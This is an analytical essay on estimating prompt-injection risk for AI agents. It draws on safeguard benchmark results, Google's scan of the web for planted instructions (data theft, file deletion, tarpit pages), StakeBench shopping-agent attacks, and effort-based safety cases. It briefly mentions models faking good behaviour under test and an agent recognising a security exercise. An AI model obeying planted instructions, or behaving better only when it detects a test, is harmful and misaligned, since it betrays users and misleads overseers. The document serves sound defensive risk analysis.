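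Between the two cards, the attack success rate with safeguards fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0% for Opus 5. Most of that fall came from the safeguards, not the model, because Opus 4.8 with auto mode already had only one success in 1,290 attempts. A difference of one success means little. Without extended thinking, attacks on Opus 4.8 never succeeded under the May safeguards and succeeded once under auto mode.

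No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode, but this is also weak evidence about how well auto mode works. About 406 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. If auto mode let through the same share of the roughly 48 attacks that worked on Opus 5 without safeguards, we would expect 0.1 successes. The more vulnerable models are a much stronger test because hundreds of attacks worked on them without safeguards, and auto mode stopped nearly all of these.

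The same kind of safeguard can be far less effective elsewhere. These are the May results for single attempts on Opus 4.8.

| Environment | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Graphical interface | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |

With 200 attempts, the attacker broke 7 of the 14 graphical-interface scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. Safeguards also vary in effect between versions. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with an older set and 1.4% with an improved one. A firm therefore can't assume that safeguards will reduce attack success in one product as much as they did in another.

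The figure a firm should use depends on what it buys. VentureBeat points out that the safeguarded browser figures apply to Anthropic's own products, and that developers who call the model directly get it without those safeguards. A user of Claude Cowork, one of those products, always has the probes but may not have auto mode. The July card gives no browser result for probes without auto mode, and its browser results don't show how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

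### Planted instructions on the web

Estimating the chance that an agent will meet an attack requires data from outside the test. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers looked for known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and checked the results by hand.

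Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, notes asking AI systems to add context to their summaries, and attempts to promote a business over its rivals. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections aimed to steal data, and others would have deleted the files on the user's computer. Google judged that these attacks were mostly experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and saw few signs of the advanced methods in published research. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of such attacks the same week.

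The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year, though three months is a short period to project from.

Google gave no count of malicious pages, so its study doesn't provide a figure to replace the invented 1 in 100,000. A count wouldn't be enough, because agents don't open pages at random. An attack planted in a review on a popular shopping site might reach more agents than attacks on a thousand abandoned blogs. The scan also left out most social media and couldn't detect attacks sent by email. Searching for known phrases finds crude attacks but tends to miss an attack that looks like an ordinary bill.

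For planted web pages, the evidence suggests that the typical attacker in early 2026 was closer to someone who plants one fixed text than to someone who runs an automated search with 200 attempts. That could change quickly. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work. The chance that an agent encounters an attack therefore depends partly on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do, because more people will plant them if they start to work more often or if agents handle more money.

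### Who bears the damage

The amount of damage measured also depends on whose losses are counted. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, which tests shopping agents on a simulated online store. The attacker can write reviews, ratings and product details, and aims to harm the user (an unwanted purchase, a leaked address), a seller (a cancelled order, a distorted rating) or the platform that runs the store.

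The sweep covered two agent systems, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,168 attacked runs. GPT-5 labelled the outcomes and agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time. Attack success rates for text planted in the store ranged from 42% to 69%. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the rate by 27 points in NanoBrowser but by only one point in BrowserUse, so a firm can't infer its own agent's rate from the model alone.

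| Target of the attack | ASR, NanoBrowser | ASR, BrowserUse | User's task disrupted, NanoBrowser | User's task disrupted, BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 49.5% | 50.5% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Seller | 60.0% | 56.7% | 35.0% | 38.7% |

Attacks on users succeeded about half the time and usually didn't stop the agent from completing the task. A shopper who gets the requested delivery has no obvious reason to look for a leaked address, so the attack is more likely to go unstopped. In attacks on sellers, much of the loss falls on someone who never chose to use the agent. A shopper applying the loss formula would count little or no damage from a rival seller's lost sale, while the store's owner might count a lot. Every attack on a user or seller in the benchmark also harmed the platform in some way, for example by imitating its official notices.

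Multiplying the average success rate by the average damage can also misstate the risk. In StakeBench, Wang and colleagues varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's task. On BrowserUse, the attack succeeded in 71% of runs when it promoted another product of the kind the user wanted, in 31% when the product came from a different category, and in 6% when the goal wasn't a purchase at all. Suppose these attacks cost the user 5, 50 and 500 euros when they succeed. Multiplying the averages gives a loss of 66 euros per attack, but the correct average is about 16. A firm should calculate the loss for each kind of harm separately, then add up the results.

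Another of their experiments separates how often an agent falls for an attack from how often it encounters one. One kind of attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent had to complete the whole shopping task, and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. Most of the gap seems to come from runs in which the agent failed before reaching the text, which would mean it reached the text about 73% of the time. A more capable agent would get there more often, so its users could suffer more successful attacks even if it were no easier to fool.

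These results come from a single store and older models, and Wang and colleagues tested no defences, so the rates don't apply to current products. The reasons for separating harms by victim still apply.

### A safety case built on attacker effort

The loss formula gives an estimate, but a firm may have to justify the stronger claim that the risk is acceptably low. Engineers do this with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

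*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how measured attacker effort can support such an argument. The threat is a novice who asks an AI assistant for help with a large-scale attack. A red team tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes.

A model then converts the delay into risk. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and, without safeguards, would make ten a day. If getting past the safeguards takes 20 days in total, the novice reaches on day 30 the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 10. Some novices will have given up by then. The developer estimates how many attempts there are per year, how long people are willing to keep going, and how much damage a success does:

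risk = attempts × damage × average over attackers of the chance of success in the time they spend.

Subtracting the risk without the assistant gives the risk that the assistant adds.

For agents, the number of tries can replace time, and a sweep's ASR@k then gives the chance of success. Suppose 90% of the people who attack the office assistant send one email and have a 0.2% chance of success, 9% send 15 and have a 2.0% chance, and 1% send 200 and have a 10% chance. The average chance of success per attacker is 0.46%, and the most persistent 1% account for more than a fifth of it. A firm that measured only single attempts would estimate 0.2% and miss most of the risk.

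The complete argument has six premises:

1. The assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one known pathway.
2. The red team's results don't overstate the effort that real attackers need.
3. The model doesn't understate the risk that follows from that effort, now or over the next month.
4. The estimated risk is below the threshold.
5. If the risk starts to approach the threshold, the developer corrects this within a month.
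6. The safeguards stay in place.

Agents can usually cause harm in more than one way. StakeBench found 12 kinds of harm in one online store. But an agent can act only through its tools, so a firm can list what each tool could do and estimate the risk for each. The argument about risk can be much shorter for an assistant that can only read mail and fill in a calendar than for one that can also pay bills.

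The claim about effort requires realistic tests, the same safeguards as in deployment, and red-teamers at least as capable as the attackers. A firm can meet the safeguards condition by testing the product it will use, in the same mode. The condition about red-teamers is harder to meet. Clymer and colleagues need them to outperform novices with less than $30,000, but an agent that makes payments may attract professional criminals. Google's findings make it reasonable to assume that red-teamers are at least as capable as the attackers behind most planted web pages in early 2026, but don't support that assumption for an attacker who targets one firm.

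Test results also reflect the risk in deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Clymer and colleagues discuss models that deliberately fake good behaviour, but results can mislead even without deliberate faking. In the email challenge, the agent recorded that it was probably in a security exercise, so it may have looked safer there than it would be in an ordinary inbox.

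The risk model transfers least well. It assumes that an attack takes at least two weeks, that attempts are independent, and that a fixed number are spread evenly over the year. But an injected email can trigger a payment in seconds, and a single injection on a public page can reach thousands of agents. If it works, others will copy it. Effort also deters a thief only if it costs more than the expected gain. The *SecPO* training raised the mean cost of a successful attack to about $35, not counting failed searches. That wouldn't discourage someone hoping for a payment of 2,000 euros.

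Fast attacks also undermine the promise to correct problems within a month. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after someone found a way around all the safeguards, because novices need that long to finish an attack. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. A firm can slow some of these threats. For example, if it holds every payment to a new account for two days, it has time to notice a successful attack and cancel the payment.

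Keeping the safeguards in place depends on the firm as well as the developer, since users may switch off a protective mode or add a new tool. Attackers also change. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection isn't a problem to solve once and move on from. That fits Clymer and colleagues' policy of continuing to test after release, with authority to restrict access if the results worsen.

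An effort-based safety case is therefore plausible for an agent with few tools and slow, reversible actions, but its premises about timing fail for an agent that can make large payments immediately, even if the measured attack success rate is very low.

### Using a sweep to decide

The best argument for relying on a sweep is that many decisions don't require an accurate estimate of every factor. If two assistants would do the same job with the same controls, their exposures, attackers and damages are roughly equal, so their expected losses differ mainly because of their attack success rates. On the IPI benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was ten times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Opus 5. The expected loss from an attacker who makes 15 attempts would also be about ten times as high, whether attackers target one firm in ten or one in a thousand.

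A sweep can also be enough to decide on deployment when the measured success rate is far from the break-even rate. Suppose the payment tool would save the firm 5,000 euros a year in staff time. With the earlier inputs for the targeted attacker, the expected loss is 10,000 euros times the success rate, so the tool saves more than it loses if the rate is below 50%. A measured rate of 60% would be enough to reject the tool, since a better attack could only raise the rate. If the measured rate were 2.0%, the true rate would have to be 25 times as high to change the decision.

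The best argument against this is that errors of that size do occur. PIGuard's measured rate on GPT-4o-mini was 0% under a fixed attack and 28% under an adaptive one. The firm's guess of one targeted campaign in ten years could also be wrong by a factor of ten, and the two errors would multiply. Results also go out of date. Anthropic has already released Claude Opus 5.5, so a sweep of Opus 5 no longer describes its newest Opus model. A reassuring number could even increase the risk if it led the firm to drop the manager's confirmation.

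Willison makes a related objection to filters, arguing that one that catches 99% of attacks is effectively useless because an attacker will look for the 1% that still work. The argument holds for a persistent attacker, who would have an 87% chance of getting through at least once in 200 independent attempts, but not for planted pages that each agent reads once. In that case, the same filter would prevent 99% of the losses until attackers learned to avoid it.

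The objections are decisive when one successful attack could do damage that the firm can't afford or undo. Willison, who was impressed by the 6,000 failed emails, still advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. Such a firm should limit the damage directly, for example by capping the assistant's payments to unfamiliar accounts at 5,000 euros a year. Even if an attacker succeeded every year, the loss through those payments would be no more than the tool saves. The firm could then use the sweep to help choose between assistants, without relying on a low success rate to stay in business.
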